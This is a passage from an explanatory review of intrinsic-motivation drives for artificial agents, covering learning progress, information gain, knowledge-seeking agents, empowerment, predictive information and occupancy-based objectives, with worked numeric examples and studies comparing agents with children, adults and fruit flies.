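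Runs on the real robot took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues trained a simulation on several thousand of the robot's actions and ran the experiment 200 times. The simulated robot had a period of repeated successful biting in every run and of repeated successful bashing in 78% of them. In 34% of the runs, it went through the full sequence of looking around, then biting and bashing at random, then learning to aim each movement.

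The experiment shows that learning progress can organise behaviour into stages, but some of the order came from the design. Biting had three adjustable settings and bashing had four, so biting was easier to learn. The designers had also supplied the movements, and the toys returned to rest after every action, so the robot never had to plan ahead.

Oudeyer and colleagues had their robot maximise only its next reward because this made the results easier to interpret, but they note that any reinforcement learning method could choose its actions. This fits the claim of Biehl and colleagues that a motivation leaves action selection open. The drive is harder to separate from learning, because two robots with the same drive and the same experiences can receive different rewards if their predictors learn differently. A predictor that memorises a fact after one example shows a brief burst of progress,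 while a slowly learning network shows modest progress over many trials.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber also expressed learning progress in terms of compression. An agent that assigns probability $q$ to an observation can store it in about $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a better predictor produces a shorter record. The agent rewards itself for discovering regularities that shorten the record. If its old model needs 100 bits for a series of observations and its updated model needs 60, its reward is 40 bits. A hundred tosses of a fair coin take about 100 bits under either model, so they give no reward.

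Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, writes a reward of this kind as

$$r_t = L(\theta_{\text{old}}; D) - L(\theta_{\text{new}}; D),$$

where $L$ is the total surprise of a model over a stretch of experience $D$. The two versions of the model are one update apart, and both predate the observations in $D$ that they have to predict. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that had memorised a stretch of static would appear to have made progress on it. The paper sets out a research agenda and has no experimental results. Like learning progress, the drive requires a model that learns and some way to compare its earlier and later versions, but here the model must give probabilities and not only a best guess.

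Recent results for learning progress are good, particularly where there is noise. Hou and colleagues use two neural networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the estimated old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. In MountainCar, their agent covered 76.5% of the bins without noise and 67.0% with it, the smallest drop of the seven methods tested. But without noise, four other methods covered more, including inverse-dynamics curiosity, whose coverage collapsed when noise was added.

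Their agent also did well with images. In a three-room maze where one wall displayed random pixels, it visited an average of 1,434 of the 2,176 possible states, more than any competing method. On the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. The case for learning progress is therefore strongest where an agent cannot avoid noise or can produce it by its own actions.

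### Information gain

An agent can measure its learning progress only after it has learned something. If it assigns a probability to each possible model of the world, though, it can estimate in advance how much an action is likely to teach it. Biehl and colleagues call the drive to maximize this estimate knowledge seeking, and cite work by Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber from 1995 as an early example.

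Let $\Theta$ be the unknown parameters of the agent's model, $S$ the future observations, $a$ the actions the agent is considering and $m$ its memory. The expected information gain is the mutual information between the observations and the parameters:

$$I(S;\Theta \mid a, m) = H(S \mid a, m) - H(S \mid \Theta, a, m).$$

The second entropy measures the noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the parameters. The known fair coin gives $1 - 1 = 0$ bits, and the drawer coin gives $0.81 - 0.5 = 0.31$ bits. Because the formula subtracts the noise, pure static scores zero once the agent knows it is static.

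The same quantity is the expected change in the agent's beliefs, $D(q(\theta \mid s) \,\|\, q(\theta))$. Heads would change the agent's beliefs about the drawer coin by 0.08 bits, and tails, which would settle the question, by 1 bit. Weighted by their probabilities of ¾ and ¼, these again average 0.31 bits. An agent can calculate this average before it acts, or act first and reward itself for the change that occurs. Only the first requires it to imagine what it might observe. Aubret and colleagues warn that the literature is misleading about the difference between the two.

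The reward runs out as the agent learns. After ten heads in a row, the agent expects to gain only 0.005 bits from another toss of the drawer coin. If there are finitely many possible models, the total information an agent can expect to gain in its lifetime is at most the entropy of its initial beliefs, which is 1 bit for the drawer coin. By contrast, an agent that seeks surprise expects 1 bit from every toss of the fair coin.

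Information gain is defined only if the agent has a distribution over models; a single predictor is not enough. The models must also allow for noise, because information gain protects an agent from the noisy television only if the agent can recognise the static as noise. Suppose an agent believes that a hidden list fixes the result of every coin toss in advance, and that all possible lists are equally likely. Each toss reveals one more entry on the list, so the agent gains 1 bit per toss and never loses interest in the coin.

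### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau and others studied this drive in universal reinforcement learning, a theoretical field that assumes as little as possible about the environment. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, survey the resulting agents. Each agent considers a set of hypotheses $\nu$ about its environment, gives each a weight $w_\nu$, and combines their predictions into a mixture:

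$$\xi(s) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(s).$$

An observation can be unpredictable under this mixture because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true or because the hypotheses themselves include randomness. Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agents, from 2011, did not distinguish these two causes. One of them maximises $-\log \xi(s)$, the surprise of the observation. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that the 2011 agent worked only in deterministic environments and otherwise "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

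This agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans with unlimited computing power, yet it falls into the same trap as a simple robot that seeks prediction errors. The fault therefore lies in the drive, and better inference would not remove it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) confirms that seeking surprise and seeking information are the same when every hypothesis is deterministic. They differ when the environment is partly random.

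Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain. Aslanides and colleagues show that its expected value is

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\, D(\nu \,\|\, \xi),$$

the average divergence of the individual hypotheses from the mixture. For the drawer coin, the divergence is 0.42 bits for the two-headed hypothesis and 0.21 for the fair one, which average 0.31 as before. If every hypothesis gives the same probabilities for the next picture on a television, each agrees with the mixture and the value is zero, however random the pictures are.

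Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent does not treat noise as information, that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids actions leading to traps it could never escape. These results cover environments that involve chance, including the case where the agent considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight.

A Bayesian agent ordinarily learns to predict only the consequences of actions it actually takes. If it always turns left, it may predict perfectly what happens in the left corridor and remain wrong about the right one. An agent that seeks information has a reason to try the right corridor as long as its hypotheses disagree about what happens there.

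This makes information gain useful to agents with a task as well. AIXI, the standard theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent, maximises reward but does not explore enough to be sure of eventually acting well. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that sometimes goes on exploratory expeditions, preferring the informative ones. The paper proves that the value of Inq's behaviour approaches the best possible value with probability 1, provided the true environment is among its hypotheses. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports a similar guarantee for pure knowledge seekers in all deterministic computable environments, and the guarantee also holds for the surprise-seeking agent.

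None of these theorems shows that such an agent would be practical. Aslanides and colleagues stress that these are models of rational behaviour, not efficient algorithms. Practical systems have to approximate the distribution over models, for instance with a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its own weights. The exploration method VIME uses one, but Aubret and colleagues observe that its benefits have appeared only in simple environments and that its reward can take a lot of computation. Other approximations, such as the disagreement among several separately trained predictors, need less computation and can behave differently.

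Hou and colleagues argue that their learning-progress reward can stand in for information gain without requiring a distribution over models. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but their theorem shows only that, under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. A larger reward therefore need not mean that the agent has learned more. But the theorem does support what matters most for the noisy television, that an agent with nothing left to learn from the static gets no reward for watching it.

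## Which drives push an agent towards control or varied experience?

An agent that values only learning has no preferences once it knows its surroundings. If it has explored both a cupboard and a hall, it is indifferent between standing in the cupboard and standing in the middle of the hall. Other drives still distinguish between the two places, because they reward what the agent can do there or how varied its experience will be, whether or not it learns anything.

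People seem to have preferences of this kind. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out that most of us would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. We want one without imagining every evening when we might need it. Salge and colleagues explain this as a preference for being prepared.

### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of this preparedness. Their 2008 paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, describes it as "quantifying the options available and visible to the organism". A lever adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can reach it and detect its effects.

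The definition comes from communication engineering. A telegraph line carries signals from a sender to a receiver, and its channel capacity is the largest amount of information it can carry, however cleverly the sender chooses the signals. Empowerment treats the world as such a line with the agent at both ends. The agent sends by acting and receives through its sensors. Let $A$ be a sequence of $n$ actions starting in the environment state $e$, and $S$ the observation that follows the last of them. Then

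$$\mathfrak{E}_n(e) = \max_{p(a)} I(S;A \mid e) = \max_{p(a)} \left[ H(S \mid e) - H(S \mid A, e) \right].$$

The first entropy measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how much of that variety is due to chance. Suppose an agent can press "left" or "right" and then sees where it ends up. If the buttons always work, its empowerment is 1 bit. If each press has the opposite effect one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, and if the outcome is a coin toss, it falls to zero.

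In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so the second entropy is zero and only $H(S \mid e)$ remains. This entropy is highest when all $N$ reachable outcomes are equally likely, and some distribution over action sequences always makes them so. Empowerment is therefore $\log_2 N$.

As a simple example, an agent lives in an empty five-by-five grid. It can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, walls block it at the edges, and it observes its own position.

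| Number of actions | Corner | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| 4 | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| 8 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

There are 25 sequences of two actions, but many end in the same cell, so the agent in the centre can reach only 13 cells. In the ten-by-ten maze that Klyubin and colleagues first used, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 11 to 46 reachable cells.

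Salge and colleagues recount another early experiment, which put a box in the middle of an open grid. If the agent can push the box and see it, empowerment is highest near the box, because two routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is the same in every cell. A fixed box lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks the agent's way, whether or not the agent can see it.

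The formula contains a distribution over actions that is separate from the agent's policy. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls this distribution "a device for scoring the state", and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) also distinguishes it from the distribution that governs what the agent does. For example, following the two-step distribution from the centre of the grid would spread the agent evenly over 13 cells, whereas an agent that seeks empowerment would stay in the centre.

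The agent usually works out where each single action would lead, calculates the empowerment there, and takes the action with the highest result. This greedy rule is not part of the definition of empowerment, which fits the claim of Biehl and colleagues that a motivation leaves action selection open. Calculating empowerment requires a model of what the agent's actions lead to. With five actions and ten steps, that model has to cover almost ten million sequences, so larger problems need approximations.

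### Balancing a pole without a reward

The best-known behaviour produced by empowerment is balancing. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) simulated a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it in one go, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. The agent had a model of the physics, considered all 125 three-action sequences that five motor settings allow, and followed the greedy rule. It swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced, with movements nearly the same as those of an optimal control method given the upright position as an explicit goal.

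The upright position attracts the agent because it is unstable. A weak push barely changes where a hanging pendulum will be a moment later, but it determines which way an upright one falls. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that, when actions are weak, empowerment depends on how sensitive future states are to what the agent does. The agent in their pendulum simulation looked only half a second ahead, so the upright position was far beyond its horizon at the start. It still got the pendulum upright in about 13 seconds by repeatedly moving to states with slightly more empowerment.

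Jung and colleagues also tested a bicycle that falls over unless the rider corrects it. Once it has fallen, every action has the same outcome, so empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$. Without being told that falling was bad, an agent that maximised empowerment kept the bicycle upright for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions.

Jung and colleagues still chose the time horizon, step length and amount of noise by trial and error for each problem. Some noise is essential with continuous measurements, because without it the agent could distinguish the results of any two pushes, and every state would get the highest possible score. For a two-link gymnast doing a handstand, they also gave the agent a ready-made balancing action that works only near the upright position.

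Critics object that empowerment leads to narrow behaviour. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2022), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues put an agent with five-step empowerment in a grid world where it needed food. It went back and forth between the middle of a room and a food source and visited little else. Such an agent will also ignore a useful place with few options, such as a tool cupboard at the end of a corridor.

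Salge and colleagues reply that empowerment is meant to identify good places to be once the agent knows how its immediate surroundings work, not to drive exploration, and so it complements curiosity. This answers the criticism, but it also means that empowerment alone is a poor drive for an agent that still has everything to learn.

The last row of the table shows a different weakness. With eight steps, the agent can reach every cell from anywhere, so every cell has the same empowerment. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods who had to act through human fighters of limited power in the Trojan War. Empowerment guides an agent only if the agent's foresight, senses or strength are limited.

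### Empowerment in groups

When agents share an environment, each one's actions disturb what the others can bring about. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend the definition to this case. An agent's empowerment is still the capacity of the channel from its own actions to its own later observations, but the actions of all other agents count as noise. With a single control and a single sensor, their formula reduces to

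$$\mathfrak{E} = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{V_{\text{own}}}{V_{\text{noise}} + V_{\text{others}}}\right),$$

where each $V$ is the variance that one source adds to the observation. If the agent's own actions contribute 3 and sensor noise contributes 1, its empowerment is 1 bit. If a neighbour adds a disturbance of 2, it drops to 0.5 bits.

The size of the disturbance depends on what the neighbour might do, and the agent disturbs the neighbour in the same way. Shah and colleagues therefore adjust the agents' hypothetical action distributions in turn until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can increase its own empowerment by changing its distribution alone. As before, these distributions are used only to score the situation. An egoistic agent then takes the action that leads to the most empowerment for itself, and an altruistic agent takes the one that leads to the most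 for a chosen partner.

In the first simulation, an elastic tendon links the tips of two pendulums, and each agent has a motor at its pendulum's hinge and senses that pendulum's angle. When both agents are egoistic and one is much stronger, the stronger one usually gets upright, stays there, and holds the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths are similar, both can get upright together, although each generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent would. If the right-hand agent is altruistic, the left-hand one gets upright over a much wider range of strengths than it could with an egoistic partner.

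The second simulation is a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn towards the average heading of their neighbours. Without any drive, the whole flock soon moves in one direction, and average empowerment falls because the neighbours' influence leaves each agent little control over its heading. With egoistic agents, average empowerment stays much higher, and the flock forms a band in which two streams move in opposite directions. In a variant with 100 agents, 99 followers maximise the empowerment of one leader. The followers align with one another, while the leader moves the opposite way.

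These results depend heavily on what the agents sense. In a 2019 model by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, which Shah and colleagues discuss, each agent tries to keep as many different future views open as possible. The aim is much the same, but the agents see their neighbours instead of sensing their own heading, and they form a cohesive flock moving in one direction. The designer's choice of sensor can thus decide whether a group splits or stays together.

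### Predictive information and homeokinesis

Empowerment concerns what an agent could do. Predictive information concerns only what it actually observes, and is the mutual information between earlier and later observations. Nihat Ay and colleagues proposed maximising it as a drive for robots in 2008. For a single step ahead, it is

$$I(S_t; S_{t+1}) = H(S_{t+1}) - H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t).$$

The first term is large when observations are varied, and the second is small when each observation makes the next one predictable. A stuck sensor scores $0 - 0 = 0$ bits, and a sensor that jumps at random between four equally common readings scores $2 - 2 = 0$. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* notes that complete order and complete randomness are equally worthless. A sensor that goes through the same four readings in a fixed cycle scores $2 - 0 = 2$ bits.

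Robots with this drive have looked exploratory and playful in simulations, according to *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020). Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, applied predictive information to simulated robots with many moving parts. When no central controller coordinated the parts, they began to cooperate spontaneously. A humanoid robot with a single controller developed a wide variety of movements, which depended on its body and environment.

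The measure does not depend on what causes the variety, so a robot could score 2 bits by sitting in front of a screen that cycles through four pictures. It could score higher by moving if its movements added more predictable readings, since a regular cycle of eight readings gives 3 bits. There is also some evidence that the drive does not keep a robot in one rhythm. Martius and colleagues cite an earlier result in which maximising predictive information made the controller of a noisy oscillator sweep through all the frequencies available to it.

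Homeokinesis is an older drive with a similar aim. It keeps a body in predictable motion, rather than in the steady state that homeostasis maintains. The robot has an adaptive model of its own dynamics and acts in ways that the model can predict. A robot is most predictable when it does nothing, and Salge and colleagues confirm that such mechanisms tend to lead to stable, easily predicted surroundings. Making the motors sensitive to small changes in sensor input counters this by making rest unstable. *Development of goal-oriented behavior in self-learning robots* (Martius and Herrmann, 2011) describes homeokinesis as a self-tuned balance between this sensitivity and predictability, and reports that it has produced coordinated movements in robots.

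Researchers have turned both of these drives into rules for changing the robot's controller. The robot does not list its options and rank them, as an agent driven by empowerment does. One can still define predictive information without mentioning a controller, but in these robots it is hard to separate valuing actions from choosing them.

### Varied paths

Some drives value variety without requiring control or predictability. The simplest is state entropy. If $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that an agent with policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, the agent maximises

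$$H(d_\pi) = -\sum_s d_\pi(s) \log_2 d_\pi(s).$$

An agent that divides its time equally between four rooms has an entropy of 2 bits over rooms. One that spends 85% of its time in one room and 5% in each of the others has 0.85 bits. The value of visiting a room therefore also depends on where the agent spends the rest of its time.

Elad Hazan and others who have worked on state-entropy objectives since about 2019 usually treat covering states evenly as a way to collect experience in preparation for a task, since an agent that has been everywhere has the data it needs when somebody later gives it one.

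Causal entropic forcing, which Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed in 2013, depends on the futures possible from the agent's present position. Tiomkin and colleagues define it as taking the actions that maximise the entropy of the system's future trajectories. Unlike state entropy, it makes a place attractive when many different futures could follow from it.

The main objection to causal entropic forcing is that it counts variety the agent doesn't control. Suppose a current in one place will carry a boat to one of eight spots at random, while in another place the crew can steer to any of four. The first place offers 3 bits of entropy but no empowerment, and the second offers 2 bits of each. An agent driven by causal entropic forcing would therefore choose the first place, while one driven by empowerment would choose the second. Tiomkin and colleagues show that a variant of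 causal entropic forcing that counts only the effects of the agent's own next action is a form of empowerment. This variant got their pendulum upright in about 10 seconds.

The maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose, values variety in both actions and states, and adds it up over the whole future:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(\alpha\, H(A \mid s_t) + \beta\, H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\big)\right].$$

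The first entropy measures how much the agent varies its actions in state $s_t$, and the second measures how unpredictable the next state $S'$ is once the agent has acted. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their importance, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy with a few natural properties, including that rarer paths count for more and that the occupancy of a path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts. Mutual information does not add up in this way, so empowerment cannot be written as a sum over time steps. A negative $\beta$, which favours predictable results, gives an approximation to empowerment that can be written as such a sum.

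This drive leaves action selection less open than empowerment does. The agent's own randomness is part of what it values, so a greedy rule would lose much of that value. The formula determines the best policy, in which each action's probability rises exponentially with the value of what the action leads to. Boltzmann exploration, which reinforcement learning normally adds as a separate rule, has the same form.

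### Goals as by-products

The maximum occupancy principle contains no reward for staying alive, but dying still reduces an agent's total reward. Take $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that can always choose freely among nine moves gets $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits per step, or 31.7 bits in total after discounting. A dead agent's only "action" is to remain dead, so its total is zero.

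Suppose the agent has energy for one more step, and only one of its nine moves leads to food. If it picks a move at random, it gets 3.17 bits immediately but survives only one time in nine, for an expected total of about 6.3 bits. If it goes straight to the food, it gets nothing for that step and about 28.5 bits afterwards, assuming that one meal settles its needs for good. The agent therefore goes to the food almost every time, so it appears to an observer to have a goal. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) gives a similar explanation of why such agents look goal-directed, in which the long-term objective checks the tendency to maximise entropy at every step.

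Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid with four rooms and a small source of food in each. Each step used one unit of energy. The agent went straight to food when its energy was low and otherwise wandered through all four rooms. An agent with food as its reward stayed near one source most of the time, even though the researchers had made its actions random enough to match the first agent's survival. A third agent moved entirely at random and starved before it had explored much of the grid.

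In another test, the agent was a mouse with a safe home, a single source of food and a cat that chased it. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle to reach the unguarded food, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for being alive learned the same strategy but went clockwise about 90% of the time. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot observe everything. These agents switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and on what they believe about hidden states.

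*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review of such theories, builds a general account on results like these. It puts a single permanent objective at the top, such as keeping future paths varied. Temporary needs such as thirst come below it, and goals such as walking to a particular well come below those needs. Thirst matters because an animal that dies of dehydration can do nothing more. Drinking removes the thirst, but the objective remains. According to the review, having a permanent objective avoids an infinite regress, in which every goal needs a further goal to explain why the animal pursues it.

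The simulations support part of this account. The agent sought food only when it needed to, although it was never rewarded for eating. But the designers had specified an energy level, a way to restore it, and a rule that the agent cannot act once its energy reaches zero. The agent's goals came from these conditions together with the objective. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that in open space with few constraints, their agent would move at random. The criticism that pure variety is aimless is therefore correct for an agent that cannot die or run out of anything.

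The review argues that a large penalty for dying would not have the same effect as death itself, because a penalty makes an agent stay as far from danger as possible, while the occupancy principle only rules out fatal paths and keeps the rest varied. A simulated cart with a pole on top illustrates the difference, though with a reward for survival instead of a penalty. The simulation ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge. The agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly vertical, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side across much of the safe range.

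Noise is a more serious problem, because when $\beta$ is above zero the agent values unpredictable results for their own sake, as a surprise-seeking agent does. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of the four rooms noisy, so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The agent spent more time in that room as $\beta$ increased. It spent less time there as $\gamma$ increased, because a far-sighted agent takes into account that it can't reliably reach food from there. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the attraction of noise.

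An agent that values only the variety of its own actions can still get trapped. The review describes a gambler at an enormous roulette wheel with countless possible bets. Because the gambler chooses the bets freely, such an agent could play forever. Hunger would make it leave the table for a meal, but after eating it would have the same reason to play as before.

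## Do the drives lead to the same behaviour?

Two agents with different drives may still do the same thing, depending on their options. To see when their behaviour differs, suppose an agent can enter one of three rooms, each with four buttons. In the noise room, a light flickers randomly, with equal chances of being on or off, whichever button the agent presses. In the unknown-lamp room, the buttons do nothing, and a lamp is either always on or always off. The agent considers both equally likely. In the button room, each button lights its own lamp, and the agent knows which button lights which lamp.

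### Three rooms

This table gives the value of one visit in bits, according to the agent's own beliefs.

| Measure | Noise room | Unknown-lamp room | Button room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise, given the chosen button | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Predictive information between two successive looks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Observation entropy under random pressing | 1 | 1 | 2 |

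Expected surprise is the entropy of the next observation once the agent has chosen a button. The flickering light and the unknown lamp each have two equally likely readings, so both score $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. In the button room the agent knows which lamp will light, so the score is $\log_2 1 = 0$.

Information gain subtracts the uncertainty that comes from noise, so the noise room scores $1 - 1 = 0$. One look at the unknown lamp permanently removes the uncertainty about it, which gives $1 - 0 = 1$. The button room has no hidden facts to learn, so it also scores 0.

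Empowerment is zero in the first two rooms because no button changes what the agent sees. In the button room the agent can bring about four distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

For predictive information, the agent looks twice. One flicker doesn't help predict the next, so the noise room scores $1 - 1 = 0$. The first look at the unknown lamp removes all uncertainty about the second, for a score of $1 - 0 = 1$. If the agent presses buttons at random, the first lamp to light up doesn't help predict the next one, so the button room scores $2 - 2 = 0$.

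Observation entropy measures all the variety in what the agent sees, whatever its source. The first two rooms each have two equally likely readings, and the button room has four.

The last two rows depend on how the agent presses the buttons. If it always pressed the same button, the entropy in the button room would be zero. If it went through the four buttons in a fixed order from a random starting point, the predictive information there would be 2 bits. Its empowerment would be 2 bits in either case.

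A single equation connects most of the table. With $S$ for the observation, $A$ for a randomly chosen button and $\Theta$ for the hidden fact about the lamp,

$$H(S) = H(S \mid \Theta, A) + I(S;\Theta \mid A) + I(S;A).$$

The terms on the right measure noise, learning and control. Each room contains 1 or 2 bits of one of these and none of the others. Expected surprise is the sum of noise and learning, information gain is learning alone, and observation entropy is the sum of all three. Empowerment equals the control term here because random pressing is the distribution that maximises that term.

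Suppose the agent visits the unknown-lamp room and finds the lamp on. Every entry in that room's column drops to zero. The next look has only one possible result, so it has no surprise and no entropy. The agent has nothing left to learn, the buttons still do nothing, and one look can no longer reduce uncertainty about another because no uncertainty remains.

| Drive | Preferred room before the visit | Preferred room afterwards |
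|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Noise or unknown lamp | Noise |
| Information gain | Unknown lamp | No preference |
| Empowerment | Buttons | Buttons |
| Predictive information | Unknown lamp | No preference |
| Observation entropy | Buttons | Buttons, then noise |

The agent's first choice alone would not distinguish information gain from predictive information, or empowerment from observation entropy. If the button room were locked after the visit, an agent that seeks observation entropy would go to the noise room, while one that seeks empowerment would have no preference. Information gain and predictive information would also differ if the agent calculated predictive information from the lamp's actual behaviour instead of from its beliefs. A lamp that never changes would then score zero predictive information from the start, like a stuck sensor.

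The drives agree more when an agent has to learn what it can control, as it does in most interesting environments. Suppose the agent knows that each of the four buttons in the button room lights a different lamp, but not which button lights which lamp. It gains 2 bits of information from the first press, 1.58 from the second and 1 from the third, and can then work out the last button by elimination. Its empowerment in the room, calculated from its own beliefs, rises over the same presses from 0 to 1, then 1.58, then 2 bits. After one press, for example, it can choose between a lamp it knows and "one of the others". An agent driven to learn and an agent driven to increase its control would both press new buttons, and their records would look the same.

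### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players walk around a grid, look for food and water, fight monsters and make tools. Some steps depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe, and a pickaxe to mine coal. When the character dies, the player starts again with nothing in a new world.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, used the game to compare people with artificial agents. They analysed data from 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, each playing for up to 20 minutes. The players learned the controls but received no goal and saw no score. Adults took over 2,700 actions on average and children over 1,300. The researchers measured progress mainly by counting "achievements" that players were not told about, such as collecting a drink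 or making a sword.

They also trained 13 agents with each of three rewards, for a million steps per agent. APT agents were rewarded for visiting varied states, NovelD agents for reaching the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar territory, and a control group for the game's achievements. Another group acted at random. No agent was rewarded for empowerment, which takes too much computation in a game of this size.

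Lidayan and colleagues then calculated three quantities from the record of each player and agent: entropy, information gain and empowerment. They first reduced each moment of the game to a simplified state, consisting of what the player was facing and carrying, and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. Entropy was the spread of the player's time over these states. As a stand-in for information gain, they used $\log(1+N)$, where $N$ is the number of times the player had tried an action in a state. They calculated empowerment one action ahead, from the results the player had experienced, and summed it over all states.

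Adults explored further than the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure of progress, and had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment than all the trained agents. Children did about as well as the NovelD agents but covered more of the map. Adults with more achievements had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, this held for entropy and empowerment but not for information gain. The preprint, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), analysed the same numbers of adults and children, but in it only entropy and empowerment were consistently related to progress in either group. The result for information gain in adults is therefore the least secure of these.

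The stand-in for information gain is also closer to a measure of novelty. Lidayan and colleagues chose the formula because earlier work had found that it performs much like more complex measures. With logarithms to base 2, a player's first try of an action in a state scores 1 bit, the second 0.58 and the third 0.42, whatever the result. Pressing each button once would earn the same score in all three rooms of the example. The lack of a correlation in children is therefore weak evidence that they do not seek information. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children tried as many things as adults but had a poorer idea of what would work.

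Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off as people played, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues take this as a sign that entropy may matter more early in exploration and empowerment later. But the formulas alone could produce much of this pattern. For example, a player might discover ten new states a minute, have 1 bit of empowerment in each, and divide the time equally among them. After 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, the player's entropy would be 3.3, 4.3, 5.3 and 6.3 bits, and the total empowerment would be 10, 20, 40 and 80 bits. The player's behaviour stays the same, but entropy flattens because it grows with the logarithm of the number of states, whereas the total adds the full empowerment of every state.

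### Twenty drives and nine flies

A different approach is to build agents with known drives and see which behaves most like an animal. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) did this in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, comparing their agents with nine fruit flies that Brezovec and colleagues had recorded. Each fly walked in darkness for 30 minutes on a ball floating on air, with its head held in place. Activity in one region of a fly's brain weakly predicts whether it will turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later.

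Kutscher and colleagues gave their agents a simulated fly body with seven ready-made movements: walking forward, four kinds of turn, stopping and grooming. They trained one agent with each of 20 intrinsic rewards for 50 million decisions in arenas with obstacles and smells. They then switched off learning and put each agent on a virtual ball, without sight or smell, for nine half-hour runs.

Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction. The agent with random network distillation made no turns, and the one with the intrinsic curiosity module made 14,997, all to the right. The four agents rewarded with variants of empowerment behaved very differently from one another, and none behaved like a real fly. One never turned, another turned right about 500 times a minute, a third made 10,212 left turns and 4 right turns, and the fourth made 63 left and 4,850 right. The real flies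 made 1,362 left turns and 2,424 right turns in total.

The closest match was DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need". In each training episode, the agent receives one of 50 skill numbers at random, and a separate network tries to guess the number from what the agent senses. If $z$ is the skill and $q(z \mid s)$ the probability that the network gives to it, the reward is

$$r = \log_2 q(z \mid s) + \log_2 50.$$

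The reward is zero when the network does no better than chance and 5.64 bits when it assigns the right answer a probability of 1. The agent therefore learns 50 skills that lead to recognisably different sensations. This resembles empowerment, but with whole skills in place of single actions.

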